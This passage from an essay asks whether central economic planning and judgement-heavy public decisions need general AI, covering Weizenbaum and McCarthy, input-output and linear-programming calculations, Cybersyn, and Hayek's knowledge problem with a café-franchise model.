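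In *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 language models on the knowledge and reasoning that urban planners use. They scored structured questions automatically and had a panel of experts assess the open-ended answers. The models did better at analysis than at recalling facts or making judgements that combined several considerations, although factual recall is usually ranked as the most basic mental skill. The models were persistently weak at interpreting local regulations, resolving conflicts between values, and applying procedures in context, all of which a reservoir manager also has to do.

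Deng and colleagues conclude that such tasks require "irreducibly human" judgement, but a test of 25 models can't establish that. Some of the errors were invented regulations, and a planner might prevent many of those by giving the model the local code. The weakness on conflicts of value is harder to interpret, because if the experts on a panel disagree about crops and fish, there may be no correct answer to mark the model against.

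The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk (2023) raises a different objection to Smith in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*. Pamuk calls Smith's standard highly idealised, since people often fall short of it themselves. An exhausted manager, for example, might also miss the bloom. Pamuk would decide whether a person or a machine should do a job by comparing how often each gets it wrong and how much harm follows. This seems the right way to assign the job, and premise 3 requires a machine only to match what people actually achieve.

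Schrier writes in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* that Smith did not think being artificial was itself an obstacle to judgement, and that his arguments leave room for a future AI with real judgement. Smith could therefore accept a version of the threshold claim, but with a threshold well beyond the tests that GPT-5 and Astra have taken.

### The choices Weizenbaum would have kept from machines

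Joseph Weizenbaum's objection to replacing human judgement with machines applies even if the machines work. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, and was alarmed by how readily people confided in it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) distinguishes deciding from choosing. Just Tech's summary of the book describes deciding as a computation that someone can eventually program, and choosing as a product of judgement, which can take in emotions and other non-mathematical factors.

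Weizenbaum granted that computers could make legal and psychiatric decisions, and might get some of them right. But in a passage quoted by Berry (2024) in *Judging Computation*, he argued that they would do so on "bases no human being should be willing to accept". He could therefore still object to a machine making decisions during droughts, even if it always made the same ones as a human manager.

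The AI pioneer John McCarthy attacked Weizenbaum's book. Weizenbaum (1976) replied in *A Response to John McCarthy* that he saw no way to put a limit on a computer's intelligence, but that a computer learns about the world through a different kind of life, so its intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs. For example, a computer has no experience of belonging to a family that lost its orchard.

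McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, countered that people who can neither see nor hear often develop a view of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's, so different experience need not prevent understanding. This weakens Weizenbaum's argument but doesn't refute it, because those people still get hungry, have parents and expect to die. McCarthy also argued that when a program gives a bad answer, the fault lies in the assumptions someone gave it, not in rationality itself. In the reservoir example, the faulty assumption would be the $1,000 figure for salmon, and Weizenbaum could agree but still ask who chose it.

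In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, Benjamin Kuipers (1976), then at the AI laboratory of Weizenbaum's university, tried to restate the book's good points more calmly. He agreed that the cultural gulf between computers and people would make a computer unsuitable as a judge or psychiatrist, but called this a technical judgement, not a moral one. If so, a machine that understood people well enough would remove the difficulty. Weizenbaum's own wording is ambiguous about whether the difficulty is temporary. He wrote that we have no means "now" of making computers wise, which suggests that it is, but also that their decisions would "always and necessarily" rest on unacceptable bases.

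His worry about responsibility is harder to answer with a better machine. Once a computer decides, he wrote in 1972, "no human is any longer responsible" for what it says. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) connects this line to the difficulty of contesting a computer's decision. If the manager chooses the river plan and an orchard dies, the grower wants to know why, to have a chance to show that the figures were wrong, and to have someone bear the consequences if they were.

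An AGI could give the explanation, perhaps more patiently than the manager, and could revise the plan if the grower found an error. Bearing the consequences is different, because the manager can lose a job and a reputation and has to face the grower in the supermarket. It may therefore seem that no machine could take on this part of the work.

The best reply is that accountability doesn't always require someone who can suffer. A company feels nothing, yet a grower can sue it and collect damages, so a state could require insurance for every AI that manages water. That would compensate the grower, but the money would come from an insurer and an owner, and the people who put the AI in charge would still have to answer for that decision. Kuipers thought that until we know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility, a human has to be responsible for anything a machine does.

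### Abilities and roles

Forecasting rain, scheduling releases and spotting the bloom are abilities that a water board could test by comparing a machine's record with the manager's. Premises 1 to 3 of the threshold claim are about this kind of work. Estimating what people care about is also an ability. Only the unforeseen case gives much support to the idea that the machine has to be general.

Setting the weights and answering for the result are roles that people hold because others have appointed, elected or licensed them, partly for their skill. Premise 4 is about who may hold these roles. Nothing so far rules out people giving such a role to a machine, but whether they may do so in public matters is a question of legitimacy.

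In practice, a manager needs some ability to judge plans in order to fill the role. If the manager signs whatever the AGI proposes and can no longer tell a good plan from a bad one, the grower can still blame a named person, but that person can't explain or correct the decision.

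## How much of economic planning is calculation

Oskar Lange answered Mises by arguing that planners could do the market's calculations themselves. If planning consists of calculation, it needs a fast computer and a good program, but not general intelligence. Premise 2 of the threshold claim, that only a system with human-level general ability can do open-ended tasks, would then be irrelevant to planning, because a task fully written out as equations is no longer open-ended.

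### Making a plan add up

A good economic plan must be consistent. To supply households with electricity, power stations need steel, and the mills that make the steel need electricity too, so the stations must generate enough for both households and mills. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis to add up these indirect needs.

Suppose an economy makes only two things. One unit of electricity uses up 0.2 units of electricity and 0.1 of steel, while one unit of steel uses up 0.3 of electricity and 0.4 of steel. Final users, such as households, want 90 units of electricity and 45 of steel. If *x*₁ is the total output of electricity and *x*₂ the total output of steel, then:

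*x*₁ = 0.2*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ + 90

*x*₂ = 0.1*x*₁ + 0.4*x*₂ + 45

Economists write any number of such equations as *x* = *Ax* + *d*. Here *A* is the table of input requirements, *d* is final demand, and *x* is gross output, which includes whatever industry uses up along the way. The solution is *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*d*, where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. In this example it comes to 150 units of electricity and 100 of steel, and the uses add up:

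| | Used to make electricity | Used to make steel | Final demand | Gross output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.2 × 150 = 30 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 90 | 150 |
| Steel | 0.1 × 150 = 15 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 45 | 100 |

A planner can also reach this answer in rounds, without inverting a matrix. Making the 90 units of electricity and 45 of steel for final users takes 31.5 units of electricity and 27 of steel. Making those inputs takes another 14.4 and 13.95, and so on. Each round is roughly half the size of the one before, so the running totals soon get very close to 150 and 100.

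For decades Soviet planners balanced supplies against uses by hand, a method that the blog post *Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016) calls "kind of a trainwreck". *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) reports that the first Soviet input-output model, in 1960, distinguished only 157 products. That is too coarse for running a factory, because a mill's managers need to know whether to roll rails or tinplate, and a category like "steel" covers both.

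The basic method also assumes that each product has a single recipe, which stays the same however much the economy makes. Samothrakis (2020) points out in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* that the equations leave out time. They treat all production as happening in one period, so a plan could rely on steel from an unfinished mill.

### Choosing the best plan

Input-output analysis calculates the output needed to meet a given demand, but it doesn't determine whether to make tractors or railway track. Planners can use linear programming to make that choice. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich devised it in 1939 while working on production in the plywood industry. As C4SS's *Mathematical Optimization and the Economic Calculation Problem* explains, linear programming is a way to find the highest or lowest value of a linear objective, such as a weighted sum of outputs, within linear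 limits. Kantorovich imagined applying it to the whole country, which gave the history *Programming the USSR* its title.

In a small invented example, a country has 100 units of steel and 70 of labour. A tractor takes 2 units of steel and 1 of labour, and a kilometre of track takes 1 of each. The planners value a tractor at 5 points and a kilometre of track at 3. The best plan is 30 tractors and 40 kilometres of track, which uses all the steel and labour and scores 270 points.

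With one more unit of steel, the country could make 31 tractors and 39 kilometres of track, for a score of 272 points, 2 more than without it. This gain in the plan's objective from one more unit of a scarce resource is called the resource's shadow price. One more unit of labour would instead allow 29 tractors and 42 kilometres of track, for 271 points, so the shadow price of labour is 1.

Suppose an engineer proposes a tractor that takes 1.5 units of steel and 1.5 of labour. At the shadow prices, the old design costs 5 points and the new one 4.5, so the factory should switch. Here the planners can make this comparison without anyone buying or selling anything, although Mises thought it needed market prices.

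They can do so only because somebody supplied the 5 and the 3. If the planners value a kilometre of track at 4 points instead and the engineering stays the same, the best plan is still 30 tractors and 40 kilometres, but the shadow price of steel falls to 1 and that of labour rises to 3. The new tractor then takes 6 points' worth of steel and labour, against 5 for the old one, so the factory should turn it down.

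Kantorovich avoided setting such values by having planners fix the proportions of goods in advance, say three tractors for every four kilometres of track, and then maximise total output. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012) objects that this leaves the problem unsolved, because someone still has to decide on the proportions.

### How long the sums take

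In the 1930s Lange proposed that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything left over. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, he argued that computers had made even this trial and error unnecessary, and compared the market to a pre-electronic computing device.

Cottrell, an economist, and Cockshott, a computer scientist, estimated how long a mid-1980s supercomputer would need to solve the input-output equations for an economy with 10 million products, roughly the number estimated for the Soviet Union. The standard method, Gaussian elimination, takes about *n*³ calculations for *n* products, far too many to be practical. Solving the equations approximately in repeated rounds takes about *n*² calculations per round, and they allowed 20 rounds. But most products have perhaps a hundred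 direct inputs, so nearly every entry in the input-output table is zero. A program that skips the zeros needs only about 100*n* calculations per round.

| Method | Computer instructions | Mid-1980s supercomputer | LineShine (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian elimination | 10²² | 1.5 million years | 76 minutes |
| Rounds, full table | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 3 years | about 1 second |
| Rounds, skipping zeros | 2 × 10¹¹ | 17 minutes | far less than a second |

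The last column repeats the arithmetic for LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen that was still the world's fastest in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). It performs 2.2 quintillion operations a second on a benchmark that resembles Gaussian elimination, but only 22 quadrillion on one that resembles the other two methods, where fetching numbers from memory takes most of the time. The times in the column exclude loading the data. Even a laptop doing ten billion operations a second would finish the calculation in the last row in 20 seconds.

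Working in rounds and skipping the zeros together cut the computation by a factor of 50 billion, a larger gain than four decades of faster hardware produced. Lange was right about the computing for plans that only have to balance, although Cottrell and Cockshott leave data collection to another work.

Finding the best plan is harder. Shalizi estimated in 2012 that it would take about a thousand years. He generously assumed that a computer could solve a problem with 12 million variables in one second, with one variable for each product in a 1983 count of Soviet goods. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With a thousand locations, there are 12 billion variables. The best guaranteed solving time for linear programming then grew roughly as *n*³·⁵ with the number of variables, so a problem a thousand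 times larger could take about 30 billion seconds.

Shalizi also considered several ways to reduce the computation. Accepting a slightly worse plan saves very little time with the algorithms he had in mind. Computing only the shadow prices, and letting firms trade at them, is as hard as computing the whole plan. Splitting the problem into separate parts would make it much easier, but almost every industry draws on the same supply of labour. He remarks that if planners split it anyway and ignored most of the connections, each part would be very much like a firm in a market.

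Shalizi's estimate is now out of date. Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, solved a linear program with 13.6 billion variables in 32 minutes, using 76 graphics processors. They built on a method that Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *PDLP*, had used to solve eight of eleven very large problems to within 1% of the optimum, each in under six days on one machine. The method avoids the heavy algebra that Shalizi's estimate assumed. It adjusts the quantities in the plan, then adjusts the shadow prices according to which limits the plan breaks, and repeats. This closely resembles Lange's trial and error, but with simulated shortages instead of real ones.

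Shalizi acknowledged that *n*³·⁵ was only an upper limit, but he saw no good reason to expect planning problems to be easier. He calculated that it would take another half century for faster hardware to make up the factor of 30 billion. Researchers solved a linear program of that size after fourteen years, using better algorithms as well as faster hardware.

A real national plan would be much harder to calculate than their example, an artificial problem about routing flows through a network. The example had 2 million constraints, whereas a plan would need at least one for every good in every place, or 12 billion on Shalizi's figures. Each variable in the example also appeared in only about three constraints, while a product with a hundred inputs would appear in a hundred. Problems can also be hard for reasons other than size. The only one of Applegate's eleven problems that Deza and colleagues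 couldn't solve has just 32 million variables. Nobody has yet demonstrated the full calculation, but there is no longer much reason to think it would take centuries.

### Goods that come in whole units

Shalizi's other mathematical objection has held up better. Linear programming assumes that if two plans are possible, any mixture of them is possible too. But an aeroplane from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew, fuel and a runway whether it carries two passengers or two hundred, and an airline can't run three-tenths of a flight. Steel mills and software also have large fixed costs, so producing more makes each unit cheaper. Mathematicians call such problems non-convex, and no known general method solves all of them quickly.

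A ministry deciding which of 100 possible projects to build has about 10³⁰ combinations to consider. If LineShine could test one combination per operation, testing them all would take about 18,000 years.

Solvers don't usually try every combination of projects. A common method first allows fractional projects, which turns the problem into a linear program and gives an upper limit on how good any real plan could be. It then splits the problem into two branches, one with a particular project built and one without it, and solves each again. It keeps splitting in this way, discarding any branch whose limit is below the value of the best real plan found so far. If time runs out, the gap between the limit and that plan is the most that further searching could gain. Electricity grid operators use this method to decide which power stations to start up the next day. They don't need a perfect schedule,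 and a ministry that would otherwise leave the choice of projects to a committee doesn't need a perfect plan.

Non-convexity is also a problem for markets. Shalizi notes that it tends to produce monopolies and undermines the theorems that prove markets efficient. It gives little support to premise 2, because an AGI would face the same 10³⁰ combinations. An AGI might be better at guessing where to look, but so might a narrow program built for the purpose.

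### Whether planning is undecidable

A problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs. In the best-known example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If planning were undecidable, faster computers would still not solve it in every case.

In *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026) say that economic planning is undecidable in one specific sense, but they raise this only in the section on future research and don't prove it. The paper translates the core of Mises's theory of human action into formal logic. It proves that the axioms are consistent and derives familiar results from them, such as the existence of opportunity costs and, with some added assumptions, diminishing marginal utility.

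They plan to prove a result about what they call CALC, the problem of deciding whether an economy has a feasible allocation that achieves a chosen target. They say that once they add production to their system, it will contain a model economy for every possible program and input. Such a proof usually finishes by arranging each economy so that its target is reachable exactly when the corresponding program stops. A method that answered CALC for every economy would then also solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible.

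Even a full proof of undecidability would not show that a ministry can't plan well. The result would cover all model economies at once, including ones built to imitate awkward programs, whereas a ministry plans only one. If that economy has a finite list of goods, in whole units, over a fixed number of years, the number of possible plans is finite, and a program could in principle check every one. That might take far too long, but the cause would be the number of combinations, not undecidability. The ministry also needs only a decent plan, not a method that works for every conceivable target, and it can check by arithmetic whether a proposed plan adds up, as in the electricity and steel example.

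Programmers already work within this kind of limit. Turing proved that no test can determine for every program whether it stops, yet programmers regularly prove that particular programs do. Komendarczyk and colleagues describe their claim as one about algorithms running on physical devices. It would therefore apply to an AGI as much as to a spreadsheet, so it can't be a reason to wait for AGI.

Robert Murphy had earlier defended the Austrian position with Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which shows that no list can contain every real number. Cottrell, Cockshott and Michaelson dispute his number theory and the economic realism of his argument in *Is Economic Planning Hypercomputational?*

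### What the Soviet Union and Chile built

Shalizi quotes a passage from *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planning, in which a paper refutes a proposal by "Academician Glushkov" for a computer to run the economy without money. By the paper's estimate, the calculation would have 50 million variables and 5 million constraints and take about a hundred million years. In 2026 Deza and colleagues solved a problem with 40 million variables and 22 million constraints in under four minutes, on two graphics processors.

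In the 1960s Viktor Glushkov, who led a cybernetics institute in Kyiv, proposed OGAS, a national computer network for collecting economic data and managing the plan. It would have had a centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and as many as 20,000 local terminals. In 1970 the Soviet leadership declined to build the full network, so its ability to plan an economy was never tested. Ministries and factories instead installed their own separate systems, many of which couldn't exchange data.

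Chile got further with much less equipment. In 1971 Salvador Allende's government brought in Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, to design Project Cybersyn. State-run factories sent figures such as output and absenteeism to Santiago by telex, a network of typewriter-like machines. A mainframe program there checked for figures outside the expected range. Factory managers had a chance to fix a problem before it went to the next level up. The team also built a prototype control room and worked on a simulator of the economy, but neither came into regular use.

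The telex machines were the most useful part of Cybersyn. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the network to find out where supplies were short and to direct the trucks that were still running. The new regime ended the project after the military coup of September 1973. Samothrakis considers Cybersyn the closest any partly automated planning system has come to operating, though it operated only in part.

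Cybersyn's software picked out unusual numbers, and people decided what to do about them. It was not designed to compute a best plan for Chile. Cybersyn's record is some evidence that quick reporting helps in a crisis, but almost none about whether a computer could allocate a country's steel.

### A simulated contest between a planner and a market

There has been no real trial to learn from, but one can be simulated. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a computer planner with a simulated market in artificial economies with 150 sectors. Using demand data with an error of about 3%, the planner solved the input-output equations and gave priority to essential goods. In the market, 140 firms responded to prices over ten rounds. A scoring program combined eleven kinds of failure, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and violations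 of rights, into a single loss. The planner's average loss was 0.10 and the market's was 0.31. A version of the market with more hedging and smoother prices scored 0.27.

The planner won in every economy and under every set of weights. It kept winning when a search program looked for conditions that would make it lose. Fernández Salguero nevertheless says the experiment doesn't establish that planning is better, and gives several reasons why the design favours the planner.

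The most damaging flaw is that many sectors of the market had no firms. The program assigned the 140 firms to the 150 sectors at random, which left 61 sectors with no producer in a typical economy. No firm could enter an empty sector, however high the price rose there. The planner, by contrast, set a production target for every sector.

The planner and the firms also followed different production rules. The planner used the table of input requirements to work out what each sector needed, while firms produced without buying inputs from one another. This made production easier for firms in one way, but they also couldn't respond to bottlenecks further up the chain. The scoring then compared the planner's gross output with final demand. In the electricity and steel example, this would credit the planner with 150 units of electricity for users who want 90, although industry has already used 60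 of the 150.

Some of the planner's scores were fixed in advance. The code set its rights violations to zero, so no test could find any. The planner also had a rule that raised supplies of essential goods towards 94% of demand where capacity allowed, and the scoring measured unmet essential demand. The market had no equivalent, such as an emergency reserve. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left 8% of essential demand unmet and the market 78%, which probably reflects the value of an emergency rule more than the value of planning. A further hundred simulated economies gave the same ranking, but they also had the same biases.

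The simulation's input-output calculation for 2,600 sectors took less than a hundredth of a second, which supports the narrower point about computing. Fernández Salguero concludes that matrix size is not the main obstacle for static problems of this kind, and that data, incentives and conflicting goals are harder problems.

### What the equations take as given

Narrow programs can already work out how much of everything a given demand requires, find the best mix of outputs for given values, and price scarce resources without a market. They can often find good plans when projects come in whole units, and they can redo these calculations often enough to keep up with events. Cockshott, in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, described a plan-balancing algorithm whose running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the economy. Samothrakis later found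 it trivial to plan for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods on ordinary hardware, and proposes recalculating the plan every night. None of these programs is close to AGI, so premise 2 is false for this part of planning.

All of them start from information somebody else supplied: the list of goods, the ways of making each one, the capacity of each plant, and either the final demand or the value of each product. Suppose engineers find a way to make steel with 0.2 units of electricity instead of 0.3. The economy then needs 137 units of electricity instead of 150, and a laptop can work that out instantly. But until someone changes the 0.3 in the table, the program will keep ordering 150.

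Premise 1, that nobody can fully specify the task in advance, is therefore much more plausible for writing the equations than for solving them. Someone has to realise that coats in Smolensk and Moscow are different goods, or that a new process has made an old recipe obsolete. Samothrakis would ask the producers questions such as how much milk they need for one pound of cheese, and then for two. This work can easily take longer than the calculation. *Optimizing things in the USSR* quotes a Soviet-era researcher who complained that he spent 90% of his time cleaning data and only 10% modelling.

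## Knowledge that is scattered, unspoken or not yet discovered

A computer that can solve ten million equations still needs someone to supply the numbers in them. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner could ever have those numbers, because the facts behind them are scattered among millions of people and change daily. Economists call this the knowledge problem, and it is the strongest reason to think planning takes more than computing power.

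*AI and the upside-down world* (2026), published by the Dutch pension investor APG, reports that the Financial Times columnist Martin Sandbu has wondered whether AI undermines Hayek's argument. The AI company Thinking Machines thinks it doesn't. In a passage that DBx (2026) posted on the blog Cafe Hayek, the company blamed the failure of central planning on "the nature of productive knowledge" rather than a lack of intelligence. If so, even a very capable AGI would make a poor central planner, and premise 3 of the threshold claim, that AGI could do the work as well as present people and institutions, would be false for central planning.

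Some of what a planner needs to know is fact that only someone far away has noticed, some is skill that its owner can't describe, and some won't exist until someone tries to sell a new product. AI helps much more with some of these kinds of knowledge than with others.

### What the person on the spot knows

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society", Hayek contrasted scientific knowledge, which fits into general rules, with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples included shippers who earn a living by filling journeys that would otherwise be half empty. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a farmer who knows that the south-east corner of one field drains poorly.

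Hayek thought that prices let people act on such facts without anyone having to collect them. The economist Daron Acemoglu retells Hayek's best-known example in a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and everyone who uses tin has a reason to use less. A cannery can switch to glass jars without knowing whether a mine has flooded or a new industry has started buying tin. Its orders then raise the price of glass a little, so other buyers use less glass too.

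*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) divides Hayek's argument into a diagnosis, that useful knowledge is dispersed, tied to particular situations and often short-lived, and a conclusion, that decisions have to be decentralised. But dispersal alone doesn't require decentralised decisions. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) points out that a central body often works on scattered information, as an auctioneer does. In a sealed-bid second-price auction for a painting, each bidder privately writes down a price, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The auctioneer can give the painting to the person who values it most without knowing beforehand what it is worth to anyone.

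An auction is easy because each bidder reports one number about one object, whereas the farmer would have to report on every field under every possible use, and again after it rains. (Whether the farmer would report honestly is a separate problem of incentives.) Machines can do some of this reporting. A moisture sensor, for example, can detect the wet corner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that machine learning on Walmart's sales data can now beat a local shopkeeper's knowledge of surplus stock, or of which customer is loyal to peppermint ice cream. Sensors, databases and narrow forecasting programs are enough to gather plain facts like these without AGI.

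Hayek wrote that the knowledge he had in mind "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". Acemoglu infers too quickly from this that even an all-powerful language model couldn't deal with it. Statistics lose local facts because they add unlike things together, so a national total for wheat fields leaves out the wet corner of one farmer's field. A language model can read the farmer's message about that corner. It misses the information only if the farmer never sends a message or can't put the point into words.

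### Know-how that nobody can put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". Cosmos Institute recalls his view that schooling in the theory of the motorcar could never replace a driver's skill. He was right about theory, but self-driving cars learn largely from recordings of actual driving, so nobody has to explain the skill first. The same method might capture the skill of the cotton buyers in Asimov's story, because a few thousand tufts, each labelled with the buyers' verdict, would give the Machine the data it lacked.

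Cosmos Institute thinks that business is a harder case than driving. In its example, a business owner asks a bank manager for more time to repay a loan, and the manager senses that something is wrong from the owner's posture, the rhythm of the conversation and how it differs from earlier meetings. A driver mostly has to see things and move in response, whereas the manager has to interpret someone's intentions, drawing on years spent in the same town. Training data would also depend on what somebody had decided to record, so a system could learn nothing from handshakes if the bank kept only transcripts.

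The point about recording is true of any one set of data, but a bank can change what it records, and an AI that interviewed borrowers itself could learn which questions get useful answers. Cosmos Institute allows for much of this, but still claims that only a person who feels the competing pressures will notice when the usual categories no longer fit the case. A bank could test this by giving similar applications to its managers and to an AI system, then comparing how many of each one's loans go bad. Some of the managers' unease about borrowers will prove to have been a reaction to their accents.

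Unusual situations are probably the best remaining reason to rely on the person on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that systems trained on past cases do worst where such cases are few, and that people often generalise from much less. A toddler may recognise elephants after seeing a couple of pictures. Here the knowledge problem gives some support to premise 2, that only a system with human-level general ability can do open-ended tasks. A system that needs thousands of examples of each situation will always learn to handle a new one too late, while a system with broad background knowledge might need only two or three. It would also need a lasting memory, because much of the bank manager's advantage comes from remembering last year's meeting.

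### A café chain and its headquarters

Even if AI can capture what local people know, it isn't obvious that someone at the centre should make the decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig modelled this question mathematically, with examples that include a café franchise with a headquarters and two local managers.

In the model, the parties first choose whether the headquarters or the managers will own the cafés. Each party then puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they share the income according to the Shapley value, which pays each party the average amount it would add across every order in which the parties could join the business. Owning a café gives a manager something to fall back on if negotiations with the headquarters fail. This raises the manager's share and so gives the manager more reason to make an effort.

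Two numbers determine which arrangement is better:

- The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which effort becomes more productive when the headquarters directs both cafés together. If λ is 1.5, the same effort achieves half as much again.
- Local autonomy, α, is the share of a manager's productivity that remains when the manager runs the café without the headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

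Let *v* be the value of a little more effort by a manager who works with the headquarters in one café. The Shapley value gives that two-party partnership a weight of 1/6, and gives the manager working alone a weight of 1/2. If the headquarters owns both cafés, the manager's reward for extra effort includes λ*v*/6. If the manager owns one, it includes *v*/6 + α*v*/2. (Both also include the same amount for all three parties working together.) Central ownership therefore gives managers the stronger incentive when

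λ > 1 + 3α

The headquarters also has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is better overall whenever this condition holds. If α is 0.3, the condition requires coordination to make effort at least 1.9 times as productive.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's assumption that managers' local knowledge can't be transferred. A café is then useless to headquarters without its manager's knowledge, so owning the second café adds nothing to headquarters' partnership with the first manager. The coordination gain disappears from the comparison, and local ownership is always better. Hayek's reasoning is sound in this model, but if AI can transfer the knowledge, his assumption is false, his conclusion no longer follows, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

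Even with all the knowledge in one place, a headquarters can pay attention to only so much of it. The model represents this with a processing capacity, *K*, the number of cafés that the headquarters can handle out of a total of *N*. If all the managers are alike, central ownership is better when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

For ten cafés with α at 0.3, the required coordination gain falls steeply as capacity grows:

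| Cafés the headquarters can handle (*K*) | Coordination gain needed (λ) |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 6.8 |
| 5 | about 2.7 |
| 10 | about 1.4 |

If a headquarters can handle only two of its ten cafés, coordination would have to make effort almost seven times as productive. With AI that handles all ten, a 37% improvement would be enough.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since central ownership can still be better below the line, for example if the headquarters' own effort is especially valuable. The steepness of the fall also depends on the formula's harsh assumption that a café the headquarters owns but can't handle adds nothing through its manager's partnership with the headquarters. If it added its ordinary value, the requirement at *K* = 2 would be about 2.8 instead of 6.8, and better AI would make less difference.

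For a whole economy, *N* might be a million firms. The formula then depends almost entirely on the share of firms that the planner can handle, so a planner who can handle half of them needs a coordination gain of about 2.6. Nobody knows whether real economies offer gains that large. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't measure λ, α or *K* for any actual business, so their model shows the direction of AI's effect but not its size.

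AI could also favour decentralisation. If the headquarters' knowledge becomes transferable too, an independent café could buy forecasts as good as a large chain's. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this but still expect centralisation where the gains from coordination are large. The managers in their model are people who need a reason to work hard. If the headquarters replaced them with AI systems that did their best under any owner, the model's main advantage of local ownership would vanish. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that nobody can write instructions that cover every contingency, even for machines, so local AI systems might still need some authority of their own.

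### Cookies and supermarkets

Much of the evidence that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig offer for centralisation comes from American shops. In the 1980s, software at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each store when to mix dough, when to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. It worked from live forecasts of customer numbers. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said the store manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

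Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 its Retail Link system was generating replenishment orders for each store and sharing sales data with suppliers. Managers at headquarters decided what every store would stock.

Retailing as a whole has also become more concentrated. The four largest firms had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Businesses with a single shop accounted for about half of retail sales and employment in 1977 but only a third in 2007. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research finding that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow more in sales than in staff.

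The Mrs. Fields case may be good evidence against the threshold claim. A program from the 1980s took over a store manager's judgement about dough, so at least some decisions of this kind didn't require AGI.

The concentration figures are weaker evidence. Chains have gained market share largely by opening in new places, and they may have had many reasons to do so besides better information. The four biggest retailers also compete with one another and with everyone else, so their large market share isn't central planning. Walmart plans its own stock but negotiates with manufacturers who have other customers, so it can still learn from market prices what things cost. Hayek accepted that firms plan internally but denied that one planner could do without the market around them, and Walmart has never tried to do that. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that the trends so far may not predict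 what more powerful AI will do.

### Facts that competition creates

The headquarters in the café model needs knowledge that some manager already has. Economists of the Austrian school, including Mises and Hayek, also argue that much of what a planner needs to know doesn't exist until firms compete. In a passage quoted in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (Dapprich and Greenwood, 2024), Mises insisted that economic calculation is a problem of "economic dynamics", not statics. An input-output table lists only known goods and recipes, so it covers only the static part.

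Boettke, Candela and Truitt write in *The Socialist Calculation Debate* that the economist Don Lavoie gave the most thorough account of this position in 1985. Lavoie thought the two sides had talked past each other. Lange's trial-and-error pricing works for goods already in the warehouse, but the Austrians wanted to know how anyone would find out which new goods or methods were worth trying.

Boettke and Candela made the same complaint in 2023 about plans to run an economy with AI. In a passage that Conversable Economist reproduces, they argue that if one assumes perfect knowledge and static conditions, "the problem of economic calculation is solved by hypothesis". Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* makes this point by distinguishing computation, which processes data, from calculation, which compares what a resource would be worth in different uses. People have to judge that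 worth for themselves, and their judgements produce data only once they act on them.

Cosmos Institute illustrates the argument with the Sony Walkman. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, launched it in 1979 over the objections of the rest of the company. Sony's surveys had consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People came to want one partly because it existed, so a planner who followed the surveys would not have made one.

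Still, Morita had some evidence. He had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach and playing music in their cars. Cosmos Institute is probably right that no amount of data about what consumers said they wanted would have led to the Walkman, but a machine with data about what they did might have made the same guess as Morita.

Morita had what the economist Israel Kirzner called "alertness". In Kirzner's example, a mother pays five dollars for a toy that soothes her teething child. She then sees that it is only marbles in a plastic container, which she could have put together in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but hadn't thought of combining them.

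Computer simulations of planning usually leave out the invention of new products. In Fernández Salguero's simulation, a planner beat a market, but neither could invent anything new because the list of sectors was fixed and innovation appeared only as a penalty in the score. He suggests a harder test in which planners and firms both search for new technologies and make investments that they can't undo.

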